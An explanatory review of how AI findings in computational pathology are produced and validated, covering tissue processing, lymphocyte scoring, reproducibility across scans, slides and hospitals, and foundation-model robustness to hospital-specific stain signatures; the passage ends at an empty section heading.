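# Reliability and Validation of AI-Generated Findings in Computational Pathology

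## How a tissue slide becomes an AI-generated finding

Computational pathology applies image analysis and machine learning to digital scans of tissue. Pathologists diagnose cancer and many other diseases by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. A slide scanner turns the same slice into an image file, called a whole-slide image, and software can then count the cells in it, sort it into a diagnostic category or write a paragraph about it. Laboratories have adopted scanning unevenly. *What's new in digital and computational pathology 2026* (Sevim, Hajar and Sonawane, 2026) cites a 2023 international survey of 127 laboratories, in which 57% had digital pathology in place for research or clinical work, and a College of American Pathologists estimate that adoption in US laboratories was about 10% in 2024.

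An AI-generated finding is any statement about the tissue that AI software produces. It can come from a single program with fixed settings or from an agent, which is a language model that chooses and runs the programs. Either way, the finding depends on earlier steps, many of them manual, and a mistake at any step can end up in the finding.

A breast cancer researcher might ask for the density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in a tumour's stroma, the supporting tissue around the nests of tumour cells. "Density" here could mean more than one quantity. Pathologists already score these "tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes" by eye. For breast tumours, the usual score is the percentage of the stromal area that mononuclear inflammatory cells (mostly lymphocytes) occupy, according to the review *Advances and challenges in biomarker guided management of triple-negative breast cancer*. But a study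 of rectal cancer, *AI-powered immune profiling from histopathology slides for chemo-radiotherapy outcome prediction*, reports lymphocyte density as a count per 2 mm² of tumour.

### From biopsy to scan

Tissue starts to degenerate as soon as it loses its blood supply. To stop this, the clinic fixes the biopsy in a formaldehyde solution, which links the proteins to one another and holds the cells in shape. Too little fixation permanently spoils the cells' appearance. A technician then draws out the water with alcohol and xylene, soaks the tissue in paraffin wax and sets it in a wax block. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tissue's orientation in the block determines which plane the final image shows, and that a structure at the wrong angle may not appear at all.

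Next, the technician uses a slicing machine called a microtome to cut the tissue into sections 2–5 micrometres (µm) thick, then floats them on water and mounts them on glass. If a section is too thick, nuclei overlap and two lymphocytes can look like one.

The slice is nearly transparent until it is stained. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), turns nuclei blue-purple and the rest of the cell and the surrounding matrix pink. H&E doesn't mark lymphocytes specifically, so a person or a program has to recognise them by their small, dark nuclei. Immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to show where a particular protein is present, can distinguish kinds of lymphocyte that look identical under H&E. But Amgad, Stovgaard and colleagues (2020) note in *Report on computational assessment of Tumor Infiltrating Lymphocytes* that no single antibody stain reliably highlights all the mononuclear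 cells, which is one reason the scoring guidelines still use H&E.

Each of these steps introduces its own defects: folds, crushed edges, air bubbles under the cover glass, and colour that varies between laboratories. A pathologist can usually ask for another section if a fold hides important tissue, but software mostly has to work with the file it gets. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial architecture of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes adds predictive value beyond stromal TIL density*, screened 412 patients with triple-negative breast cancer (tumours without oestrogen receptors, progesterone receptors or an excess of the protein HER2) and excluded 39 because their slides were too poor to analyse. Of the 236 patients who remained after all exclusions, 42 still had slides with minor artefacts or a segmentation that needed review.

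The scanner photographs the slide in tiles or lines and joins them into one image. A bad join can cut a cell in half. A large sample can yield an image of more than 100,000 by 100,000 pixels and over 10 gigabytes, which is far too large to open at once, so the file stores copies of the image at decreasing resolution. This set of copies is called an image pyramid. As with an online map, the viewer loads a coarse level to show the whole slide and a fine level to show a few cells.

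Software needs the width of tissue that each pixel covers, and the "40×" on the objective lens isn't enough to determine it. Dammak and colleagues give the example of two scanners at 40×, one of which produces 0.5 µm per pixel and the other 0.25 µm. A nucleus 7 µm across is 14 pixels wide in the first image and 28 in the second. If a program uses the wrong one of these values, it will look for nuclei of the wrong size and get every area wrong by a factor of four. Small pixels also don't guarantee a sharp image, because the lens limits the detail and resampling the file can't restore detail the lens didn't resolve.

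### From pixels to a result

Almost all analysis software begins by cutting the slide image into square patches, because the whole image is too large for a neural network to process at once. A typical patch is 1,024 pixels on a side, so an image of 100,000 by 100,000 pixels yields about 9,500 patches. A first program then discards those that show only bare glass.

If the software works from individual cells, the next step is mainly segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to a cell, a nucleus or a type of tissue. For the lymphocyte request, the software has to outline the relevant stroma and then segment the lymphocytes within it. Outlining the stroma is probably harder than it sounds. Amgad and colleagues say the stromal region must exclude dead tissue, normal ducts, cancer that has not yet invaded, the organised immune clusters called tertiary lymphoid structures, and artefacts.

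In the study by Yang and colleagues, two breast pathologists drew or checked the outlines of the tumour and its stroma. A network called StarDist outlined the nuclei at 0.5 µm per pixel, and a separate classifier identified which of them were lymphocytes. The classifier had learned from 2,800 nuclei that pathologists had labelled on 30 slides. The density is the number of lymphocytes in the stroma divided by the stroma's area.

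The other route skips the cells and uses a pathology foundation model, a network already trained on an enormous number of tissue images. Sevim and colleagues report that one such model, Prov-GigaPath, was trained on 1.3 billion patches. The model turns any patch into a list of numbers, called features, which describe texture, colour and arrangement in a form that other programs can reuse. An individual number may not correspond to anything a pathologist would recognise.

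The software then has to get from thousands of feature lists to one answer for the slide. The usual method is multiple instance learning. The developer supplies a label for the slide as a whole, such as "cancer" or "30% lymphocytes", and never says which patches earned it. In a common version, the network learns to give each patch a weight, and the slide's features are the weighted average

s = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ,

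where h₁ to hₙ are the features of the n patches and the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and add up to 1. A final small network turns s into the answer. Patches that carry no information get weights near zero, which is the point of the method: a slide with one small cancer is mostly normal tissue, and labelling every patch "cancer" would teach the network nonsense.

Scoring a slide without marking individual cells saves a great deal of labour. *ECTIL* (2025) describes a model that scores lymphocytes on a breast slide in a single step after training on only a few hundred samples. However, because the model marks no cells, nobody can check its score by recounting them.

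### Four kinds of finding

Software of this sort produces statements that look alike on the page and can go wrong in quite different ways.

A measurement such as "lymphocytes occupy 30% of the stroma" can be wrong because the AI misidentified cells, marked the wrong region or miscalculated the percentage. Small stromal cells cut end-on, dying cells and neutrophils can all be mistaken for lymphocytes. Confusing neutrophils with lymphocytes is especially serious because, as Amgad and colleagues note, neutrophils tend to be associated with worse outcomes and lymphocytes with better ones.

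A classification assigns the slide to a category ("invasive carcinoma"), while a prediction gives the odds of a future event ("70% chance of responding to chemotherapy"). A classification is wrong when it disagrees with the reference standard, the expert judgement or later test that counts as the right answer. The reference standard can also be wrong. For example, a patient's diagnosis sometimes comes from a different block of tissue, and the slide in the data set may contain no cancer. Predictions are harder to check because one patient who fails to respond doesn't refute a 70% chance. It would be refuted if only forty of a hundred patients with that prediction responded. The agreement between predicted and observed rates is called calibration. *Machine learning-based assessment of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer histopathology* (Dunenova, Sarsembayev and colleagues, 2026)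 reviewed 51 studies and found that only one had checked calibration, while about half had tested their model on outside data.

A written report makes many claims, so it can contain several errors at once. It can describe a feature that isn't there, omit one that is, or use "diagnostic of" where the tissue supports only "suggestive of". It can also describe the slide correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis. Dammak and colleagues mention two bowel diseases, ulcerative colitis and a colitis that accompanies diverticula, that can look the same on the slide. Only the clinical history separates them, so a model that isn't given the history should not choose between them.

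The final type of finding is a research association, which is a claim about a group of patients. Yang and colleagues combined four measures of how closely lymphocytes gather around the tumour into one index, and found that patients with a higher index more often had no invasive cancer left after drug treatment. The odds of this outcome rose 2.79-fold for each standard deviation increase in the index. Even if the software identified every lymphocyte correctly, the association might not hold in general, because it could reflect chance, some other difference between the patients, or a peculiarity of the one hospital they all came from. There is some reason for caution, because plain lymphocyte density added almost nothing to the prediction in this cohort, although earlier studies have consistently linked it to response. Either the index already captures the predictive information in density,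 or these patients are unusual. Testing patients from a second hospital would help show which explanation is right.

### Sensitivity, validity and the other terms of the trade

| Term | Meaning | For the lymphocyte request |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of the real positives that the software finds | Of the real lymphocytes in the stroma, the share it marks |
| Specificity | Share of the real negatives that it leaves alone | Of the other cells there, the share it leaves unmarked |
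| AUC | Chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Chance that a lymphocyte-rich tumour scores higher than a lymphocyte-poor one |
| Repeatability | Agreement between results obtained again under the same conditions | The same file, software and settings give 30% twice |
| Reproducibility | Agreement when the team, software installation, scanner or laboratory changes | Another hospital scans the same glass slide and also gets about 30% |
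| Analytical validity | The system measures what its makers claim, accurately and consistently | Lymphocytes really do occupy about 30% of the stroma |
| Clinical validity | The result corresponds to the patient's disease, outcome or response to treatment | Patients with a higher density survive longer |
| Clinical utility | Using the result improves care | Patients do better, or as well with less treatment, when doctors act on the density |

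A classifier's accuracy is hard to interpret without the mix of cells in the test set, because the same sensitivity and specificity can produce much less reliable counts in tissue with a different mix. The lymphocyte classifier of Yang and colleagues had a sensitivity of 0.85, and 87% of the nuclei it labeled as lymphocytes were lymphocytes. Together with its overall accuracy of 0.89, those figures imply a respectable specificity of about 0.92 on a test set in which about 40% of the nuclei were lymphocytes. If the same error rates held in a sparse region with 50 lymphocytes among 1,000 nuclei, the classifier would find about 43 of them and mislabel about 76 other nuclei as lymphocytes, so it would report more than twice the true number.

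AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. *ECTIL* reached an AUC between 0.80 and 0.94 against a pathologist's scores in five outside groups of patients. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a program that returned half the correct density for every tumour would have the same AUC as a perfect one, but it would put many patients on the wrong side of any fixed threshold.

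To test reproducibility, Yang and colleagues had two pathologists independently review the tumour and stroma outlines for 60 cases. Agreement for the recalculated index was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the index is reproducible across readers, but the test did not cover changes of scanner or laboratory.

The three kinds of validity and usefulness come from medical testing in general. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), treats analytical validation as technical performance and states that it is "not validation of the item's usefulness".

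An AI system can have clinical validity without good analytical validity. In *The analytical and clinical validity of AI algorithms to score TILs*, Martínez Vidal, Tsiknakis and colleagues (2024) ran ten AI models that score tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes on slides from 215 Swedish patients with triple-negative breast cancer. The models' rankings of the tumours correlated only moderately with the pathologists' scores, from 0.63 to 0.73. Yet for eight of the ten models, higher scores were associated with fewer recurrences and deaths, and the strength of the association was very similar across the eight. This is probably because the link between lymphocytes and outcome is strong enough to be detected even when the scores are inaccurate. A model's success at predicting survival is therefore poor evidence that its lymphocyte scores are correct. The pathologists' scores were also an imperfect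 reference, because two experts each read a separate half of the slides and their readings couldn't be compared.

The clinical validity of the density itself is well established when pathologists read it. *Tumor-Infiltrating Lymphocytes in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer* (2024) pooled 1,966 patients from 13 centres who had surgery, some with radiotherapy, but no chemotherapy. Among those with stage I tumours, 95% of patients with a density of 50% or more were alive after five years, compared with 82% of those below 30%. Density is therefore a *prognostic* marker, meaning it indicates how the disease is likely to progress. Because none of the patients had chemotherapy, the study can't show whether density is also a *predictive* marker, which would indicate who benefits from a particular treatment.

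They also cannot show what happens when doctors start to act on the number. The Netherlands Cancer Institute's *OPTImaL* trial addresses this question of clinical utility. It aims to enrol 490 patients with early triple-negative breast cancer and tracks recurrence in those who skip chemotherapy after surgery because their stromal lymphocyte density is high.

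## Repeating a fixed analysis on the same slide, a new scan and another hospital's tissue

Suppose a laboratory fixes every step of its lymphocyte analysis and gets a density of 30% for one tumour. How much the result changes in a repeat analysis depends on what else has changed. The repeat might use the same image file on the same computer, another team's version of the program, a new scan of the same glass slide, a nearby slice of tissue, another block of the tumour, or tissue from a different hospital. An analysis can pass one of these tests and fail another, so calling it "reproducible" means little without specifying what changed. When a language-model agent picks the tools, its choices can also vary between runs, but here the steps stay fixed.

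### The same file and the same code

A computer usually gives the same answer when it repeats an analysis, provided that a large number of conditions all stay the same.

Random numbers are the obvious possible cause when a repeated analysis gives a different result. Training a network uses them to set the starting weights and shuffle the patches, and some programs also analyse only a random sample of each slide. Two runs of such a program can cover different tissue unless they start the random-number generator with the same number, called a seed.

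Library versions are easier to overlook. Analysis programs use other people's software libraries to open the slide, shrink the patches and run the network. If a new version of a library shrinks images by a slightly different method, the pixel values that reach the network change slightly. Most cells will keep their label, but some near the classifier's cut-off will not.

The magnification level matters more. Nuclei look smaller at each coarser level of the image pyramid, and a network trained at one level can do badly at another.

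Software usually discards bare glass using a threshold on colour or brightness, and a strict threshold also discards pale tissue. Suppose 1 mm² of stroma contains 500 lymphocytes. If the threshold removes a tenth of that area, all of it pale and free of lymphocytes, the measured density rises from 500 to about 556 per mm², even though the software has found the same cells.

Finally, many programs adjust a slide's colours to match a reference image, a step called stain normalisation. Changing the reference image changes the pixels that the network analyses, so the reference image is part of the method, just as the network is.

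### Rebuilding three algorithms from their papers

This would matter little if researchers always reported these settings. In *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis*, Fell, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do by rebuilding three algorithms using only their published descriptions. All three detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, and they did very well on the slides of the Camelyon challenges, two contests that Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands organised. Fell and colleagues call the algorithms Wang, Lee and Liu, after their lead authors.

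The papers described their neural networks well but nearly all the rest of the pipeline badly. Two documents about the Wang algorithm gave different patch sizes, and one of them described versions with and without stain normalisation but did not identify the reference image. The Lee paper omitted the magnification level and listed only 21 of the 24 features it said the slide classifier used. The Liu paper, the most complete of the three, did not state the magnification used to separate tissue from glass or when training was stopped.

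The scores for two of the algorithms are below. The lesion score measures how many separate tumour deposits the software finds when limited to a few false alarms per slide.

| Algorithm and measure | Published, test slides | Rebuilt, validation slides | Rebuilt, test slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, AUC for whole slides | 0.923 | 0.891 | 0.493 |
| Wang, lesion score | 0.693 | 0.456 | 0.371 |
| Liu, AUC for whole slides | 0.967 | 0.986 | 0.718 |
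| Liu, lesion score | 0.873 | 0.499 | 0.030 |

Both rebuilt slide classifiers seemed to work on the validation slides, which the team had held back from training, but the rebuilt Wang classifier did no better than chance on the test slides. Overfitting is a likely cause. The paper gave no settings for the Wang algorithm's final classifier, so the team used the software package's defaults, which can overfit, according to its documentation. Fell and colleagues caution that with so many gaps, nobody can say which one caused the failure.

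The rebuilds show that a competent group could not get the published performance from the published description. The original scores could still be correct, because the team generally filled a gap with the simplest option or one borrowed from another of the papers, and the contest winners presumably put more effort into those choices.

Sharing the code would avoid most of this guesswork, but few researchers did so at the time. In *Built to Last?*, Wagner, Matek and colleagues (2023) reviewed 160 papers from January 2019 to March 2021 in five areas: stain normalisation, tissue segmentation, cell-level features, the prediction of genetic changes, and grading or prognosis. Only 41 had public code. Among those, 20 also supplied the trained weights and 16 had tested their model on an independent group of patients.

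Foundation models have since changed this, because their makers often let other researchers run them. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) were able to run all 20 of the models they compared in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, and they published their measurement code. Many of the models learned from private slide collections, however, so outsiders can rerun them but can't rebuild them or check what was in their training data.

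### What a rerunnable record contains

A record good enough for a stranger to repeat the run needs roughly the following.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| The image file, with a checksum (a code that changes if any part of the file changes), and its pixel width | A compressed or re-exported copy can keep the old name |
| The region analysed and who outlined it | Another outline gives another density |
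| The tissue mask: method, magnification level and threshold | The mask sets the area |
| Patch size, width of tissue per pixel, overlap and sampling rule | The network expects tissue at one particular scale |
| Colour processing, including any reference image | It changes every pixel |
| The exact file of trained weights | Retraining produces a different network |
| Program and library versions, and the hardware | Defaults and rounding differ |
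| Random seeds | They decide which patches the program samples |
| The rule that turns patches or cells into one result, with its cut-offs | The Wang rebuild may have failed here |
| The training data and how the developers split it | Others need to know whether the test slides were really new |

Fell and colleagues offer a twelve-item checklist that covers much of this, from the hardware to the metrics. They wrote it for papers about training a model, so it leaves out the weights file, the seed and the identity of the slide, all of which matter when checking one particular result.

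WSInfer fills part of that gap. Kaczmarzyk, O'Callaghan and colleagues introduced this free set of tools in *Open and reusable deep learning for pathology with WSInfer and QuPath* (2024). It runs shared models on slides, including from inside QuPath, a program that many pathologists already use. Every model in its public collection comes with the trained weights, a readable description of its purpose and training data, and a configuration file. WSInfer then cuts patches at the size and scale the model requires, so the user doesn't have to guess them. For the breast tumour model, these are 350 by 350 pixels and 0.25 µm per pixel.

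Repeating an analysis also takes little computing time. On a professional graphics card, the breast model took 23 seconds per slide and processed 1,061 slides in under seven hours. But at its release, WSInfer ran only models that classify patches, so it could map regions rich in lymphocytes but could not outline and count individual nuclei. Users still have to record which slides and regions they analyzed. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also expect that promising methods will often do poorly on new images.

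### A new scan

Rescanning a slide changes the image's colours, sharpness and sometimes pixel width, even though the tissue is the same. The five Dutch hospitals that supplied slides for Camelyon used three models of scanner, with pixel widths of 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25 µm. A program that assumed 0.25 µm for a 0.23 µm scan would overestimate every area by 18% and so report 15% too few lymphocytes per mm².

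Reading the right width from the file fixes that error. Colour and sharpness are harder to deal with, because a foundation model's features reflect them too. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) computed features for Camelyon patches from all five hospitals with a model called Phikon-v2, then used an algorithm to group similar patches without any labels. The groups matched the hospitals moderately well, with an agreement of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with whether a patch contained cancer was 0.00.

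Three of the hospitals used the same scanner model, and their patches formed a single cluster. The other two each used a different model, and each formed a separate cluster. This suggests that the scanner had a larger effect than the differences in staining among the three laboratories, but it doesn't prove it, because the scanner's effect can't be separated from the laboratory's at the other two hospitals. Isolating the scanner's effect requires scanning the same glass slides on several machines. Hospitals run related checks when they validate a scanner for clinical use.

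### A nearby slice

Tissue is three-dimensional and a slide is a thin slice of it, so even a perfect program would give somewhat different numbers for two neighbouring slices. *Reproducibility of digital pathology features extracted from deep learning* (Balan and Larson, 2025) measured this difference in 50 samples of normal prostate. Each sample had three H&E sections about 50 µm apart, with about 105 µm between the first and third. The laboratory stained all the sections in one batch, and the researchers scanned them with the same settings on one type of scanner, which removed most technical differences.

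Two versions of HoVer-Net, a network that outlines and classifies nuclei, identified the cells. The researchers then compared the sections using the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that comes from differences between samples rather than between sections of the same sample. A value of 1 means the sections agree perfectly, and by a common convention 0.75 or higher is excellent. The table gives the median correlation for each type of feature.

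| Type of feature | All pairs | Neighbouring pairs | First and third sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells of each type | 0.84 | 0.82 and 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Proportion of each cell type | 0.88 | 0.91 and 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Which cell types lie next to each other | 0.88 | 0.89 and 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Unevenness of the space around each cell | 0.89 | 0.91 and 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Average distance between neighbouring cells | 0.89 | 0.92 and 0.88 | 0.85 |
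| Spread of those distances | 0.94 | 0.97 and 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mix of cell types around each cell | 0.88 | 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.84 |

Proportions were more consistent between sections than raw counts, as expected if the amount of tissue changes from one section to the next. Agreement also fell as the distance between sections grew. Averaged over all features, it was 0.79 and 0.81 for neighbouring sections and 0.73 for the first and third. This matters for the many studies that take DNA or RNA from one section and the image from another.

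Even when agreement is "excellent", readings can vary enough to put a tumour near a cut-off on either side of it. If lymphocyte density had a correlation of 0.84 and an overall standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard deviation between sections of the same tumour would be 8 points. A tumour with a true average of 30% could well measure 22% in one section and 38% in another.

Agreement was lowest for the rarest cell types, which Balan and Larson name as dead cells, neutrophils and non-cancerous epithelial cells. It is odd that non-cancerous epithelial cells were rare, because they line healthy prostate glands. The software probably gave most of these cells another label. If so, it made the same mistake in every section, and comparing sections can't detect that.

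For each of three foundation models, features from sections of the same sample tended to be closer to one another than features from different samples, but the two sets of distances overlapped heavily. With H-optimus-0, the median distance was 1.28 within a sample and 1.75 between samples. The overlap may be because normal prostate tissue looks much the same from person to person. The study used frozen tissue from one institution and included no tumours, which could easily vary more.

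### Another block of the same tumour

A pathologist usually has several slides from a tumour and looks at all of them, but most AI studies use only one. In *Slide Selection Introduces Sampling-Induced Prediction Uncertainty in Digital Pathology AI*, Koyun, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the slide changes but the patient, the model and the correct answer stay the same.

The researchers trained six kinds of multiple instance learning model on one public set of breast cancers and tested them on another, which had 400 slides from 122 patients. The models had to identify tumours with a high recurrence score and, separately, tumours positive for HER2. The researchers had calculated the recurrence score from RNA measurements as a stand-in for a commercial 21-gene test. The table shows the range of AUCs across the six models.

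| Slide given to the model | Recurrence score | HER2 |
|---|---|---|
| The most favourable slide | 0.948–0.972 | 0.867–0.919 |
| All of the patient's slides together | 0.814–0.888 | 0.708–0.804 |
| One slide at random | 0.773–0.862 | 0.653–0.768 |
| The least favourable slide | 0.460–0.636 | 0.399–0.560 |

The large gap between the first and last rows needs careful interpretation. To find the most favourable slide, the researchers looked up the right answer and picked the slide whose prediction came closest to it, which no hospital could do. Picking the extremes this way would produce a wide gap even if a model's scores differed between slides only through noise. The gap therefore shows the most that slide choice can change the result, and the effect for a typical patient will be much smaller.

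Pooling all of a patient's slides instead of using one random slide improved the AUC for every model on both tasks, by 0.026 to 0.041 for the recurrence score and by 0.036 to 0.073 for HER2. The models needed no retraining because the researchers simply combined the patches from all the slides. The size of the benefit is a little uncertain because they drew the random slides only once.

Slides with very little tumour explain part of the gap between best and worst slides. When Koyun and colleagues removed slides on which no more than 5% of patches looked like tumour, one model's gap shrank from 0.346 to 0.308 for the recurrence score and from 0.366 to 0.267 for HER2. The remaining gap could come from real differences within the tumour or from folds, freezing damage and uneven staining, and the study can't separate these causes. Some of the test tissue was also frozen, unlike routine diagnostic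 tissue.

A tool's results can also depend on which slide is chosen, even when its scores vary little between slides. MSIntuit screens bowel cancers for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. In *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*, researchers scanned slides from one to four extra blocks for each of 200 tumours. Scores from the same tumour typically differed by only 0.04 in tumours without the defect and 0.07 in tumours with it. Yet picking the slide with the least mucin raised specificity by 15 percentage points, and picking the one with the most tumour raised it by 10. This is probably because many tumours score close to the cut-off, where a small shift changes the result. A study of slide choice should therefore report how many patients change category as well as how much the scores change.

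### Another hospital

Tissue from another hospital combines all these changes with different patients. Testing on it also exposes a fault that tests at the original hospitals can miss completely.

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a large public US archive of tumour slides with matching genetic and clinical data, and researchers have trained many pathology models on it. The tissue came from many hospitals, and each hospital's staining and scanning left a recognisable mark on its images. In 2021 Howard and colleagues described these "site-specific digital histology signatures" and their effect on the accuracy and bias of AI models.

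A network can score well by recognising a hospital's signature instead of the tumour's biology. Suppose hospital A sent 100 tumours, 90 of them aggressive, and hospital B sent 100, 10 of them aggressive. A network that called tumours aggressive only if they had hospital A's shade of pink would classify 180 of the 200 correctly. If the developers split the patients at random into training and test sets, both hospitals appear in both sets, and the test also shows 90% accuracy. Recognising that shade would not help the network classify tumours from hospital C. The obvious defence is to keep whole hospitals out of the training data and test on them.

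Foundation models make this shortcut easy to take. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five tissue sources, and trained simple classifiers on the features of ten foundation models. From a single patch, the classifiers identified the source correctly 93% to 99% of the time, but the cancer type only 69% to 83% of the time.

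That comparison is a bit unfair to the models, because every patch carries the stain, but the patches showed regular tissue and some may contain nothing that identifies the organ. The errors are better evidence that Phikon-v2 matched patches by laboratory. When its features led to the wrong cancer type, the closest patches of that type came from the same source as the misclassified patch more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

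### The robustness index

De Jong and colleagues also proposed a single number for the problem. For every patch, find the k patches with the most similar features (they used k = 50). Count how many of these neighbours show the same cancer type, count how many come from the same hospital, add up each count over all patches, and divide:

R = (neighbours of the same type) / (neighbours from the same hospital).

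A value above 1 means that biological features outweigh hospital-specific ones. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h and Virchow each scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen and colleagues released, uses the same name for a different formula. A neighbour that matches on both type and hospital says nothing about which of the two attracted it, and neither does one that matches on neither. PathoROB leaves both kinds out. As Grisi and colleagues set it out,

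RI = ΣSO / Σ(SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same biology from another hospital, OS counts neighbours with other biology from the same hospital, and the sums run over all patches. This index runs from 0 (all hospital) to 1 (all biology).

Suppose a tumour patch has 11 neighbours: 8 tumour patches from its own hospital, 2 tumour patches from elsewhere and 1 normal patch from its own hospital. PathoROB's index for it is 2/3. The older ratio is 10/9, or about 1.1, because it counts the 8 uninformative tumour patches from the same hospital in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Scores from the two formulas are therefore not comparable. Studies also use different numbers of neighbours. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25, and Grisi and colleagues used 11, 61 or 71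 depending on the dataset.

With so few neighbours, the index often has nothing to count. On the Camelyon patches, the nearest informative neighbour was typically about the 149th, far outside the 11 that the index considers. The index therefore ignored more than half the patches for every pathology model, and it ignored different patches for different models. To get around this, Grisi and colleagues score every patch with a margin,

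(b − a) / (b + a),

where a is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from another hospital, and b is the average distance to the five nearest patches with other biology from the same hospital. A negative margin means that the hospital wins for that patch. The table gives their Camelyon results, from 20,400 patches split evenly between two hospitals and between tumour and normal tissue.

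| Model | Robustness index | Patches the index could use | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.842 | 38.3% | 9.2% |
| Virchow2 | 0.806 | 31.4% | 12.9% |
| CONCHv1.5 | 0.774 | 46.3% | 17.4% |
| Virchow | 0.751 | 26.4% | 22.1% |
| H0-mini | 0.741 | 38.7% | 18.0% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.664 | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| CONCH | 0.662 | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.659 | 23.7% | 31.5% |
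| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | 0.561 | 68.0% | 34.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.515 | 13.0% | 37.0% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 19.8% | 35.4% |
| mSTAR | 0.460 | 18.0% | 41.8% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.375 | 14.4% | 47.0% |
| MUSK | 0.366 | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| UNI | 0.108 | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Hibou-B | 0.057 | 13.4% | 73.7% |
| GPFM | 0.034 | 20.9% | 75.3% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| Prost40M | 0.015 | 27.2% | 92.2% |
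| Hibou-L | 0.013 | 12.1% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.009 | 16.6% | 90.5% |

DINOv2-B, which was trained only on ordinary photographs, scored higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models. It was the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue, though still 92% accurate. Training on pathology slides evidently helps a model recognise biological differences, but can also make its output depend more on which hospital a slide came from.

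The index seems reproducible. Filiot and colleagues separately measured nine of these models on Camelyon, and the two teams' scores differed by less than 0.05 for every model. The differences probably arise because the teams took slightly different outputs from some of the networks.

But a model's score also depends on the dataset. Filiot and colleagues measured scores for Phikon-v2 of 0.02 on Camelyon, 0.62 on TCGA and 0.77 on a set of oesophageal tissue. Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA slides, had the highest typical margin of all 20 models on TCGA patches but came seventh on Camelyon. Its training data may explain some of its lead on TCGA, although it also came first on the oesophageal set.

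A low score can do harm in practice if the training data allow the shortcut. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's features, varying the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training set from none to perfect, and tested them on balanced data. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy (rank correlation 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets). The correlation was weaker at hospitals absent from training (0.64 to 0.85) because other differences also affected the results. A low score therefore signals that a classifier may learn the shortcut from unbalanced data, but it doesn't give the error rate of any particular tool.

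Whole-slide models have the same weakness. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals, only one of four such models, PRISM, had a positive typical margin. As the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger, PRISM lost on average 8% of its above-chance accuracy and Prov-GigaPath lost 24%.

### Attempts to remove the hospital's mark

Stain normalisation is the oldest remedy. A typical method estimates how much haematoxylin and eosin each pixel contains, then recolours the slide to match a reference. It can't restore sharpness or correct for differences in section thickness. More elaborate versions use networks that generate a new image, but Wagner and colleagues warn that these may alter the tissue structure. Balan and Larson repeated their foundation-model comparison after normalising the colours. The distances shrank slightly and the conclusions stayed the same. This was a weak test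 because one laboratory had stained everything in a single batch, so there was little colour difference to remove.

Augmentation randomly changes the colours and other properties of the training images so that the network can't rely on them. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) added a small set of trainable weights to existing foundation models and trained these weights with strong augmentation. The resulting features carried fewer traces of the dataset they came from. The team says only that the features "may" be more robust elsewhere, which seems right, because reducing traces of the hospital doesn't necessarily improve diagnosis.

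Researchers can also correct the features afterwards, for example by subtracting each hospital's own averages. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this cleanly. Hospitals treat different patients, so if one sees more aggressive cancers, its average reflects the disease as well as the stain, and subtracting it removes some of both. This is a serious objection for hospitals with an unusual case mix, which specialist cancer centres nearly always have.

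The strongest results so far come from retraining the foundation model itself. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to make them less sensitive to stain and scanner. Every model's average robustness index over three datasets rose, and the overall mean went from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81 and Prov-GigaPath from 0.62 to 0.89. The fine-tuning used no data from the five Camelyon hospitals, yet when the team regrouped the Phikon-v2 patches, the groups matched cancer status (0.67) and no longer matched the hospital (0.01). Phikon improved much less on those slides, and its index was still only 0.24.

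The fine-tuning that made the models more robust also made them more useful, but by less than the headline improvement of 43% suggests. That figure comes from adding up the models' places in three league tables. The average score over 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. The researchers work at Waiv, the company that developed the method. They have released two of the ten fine-tuned models, Phikon-v2 and Midnight-12k, so other groups can now test those two on scanners and hospitals of their choice.

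## Checking a count, an area or a percentage

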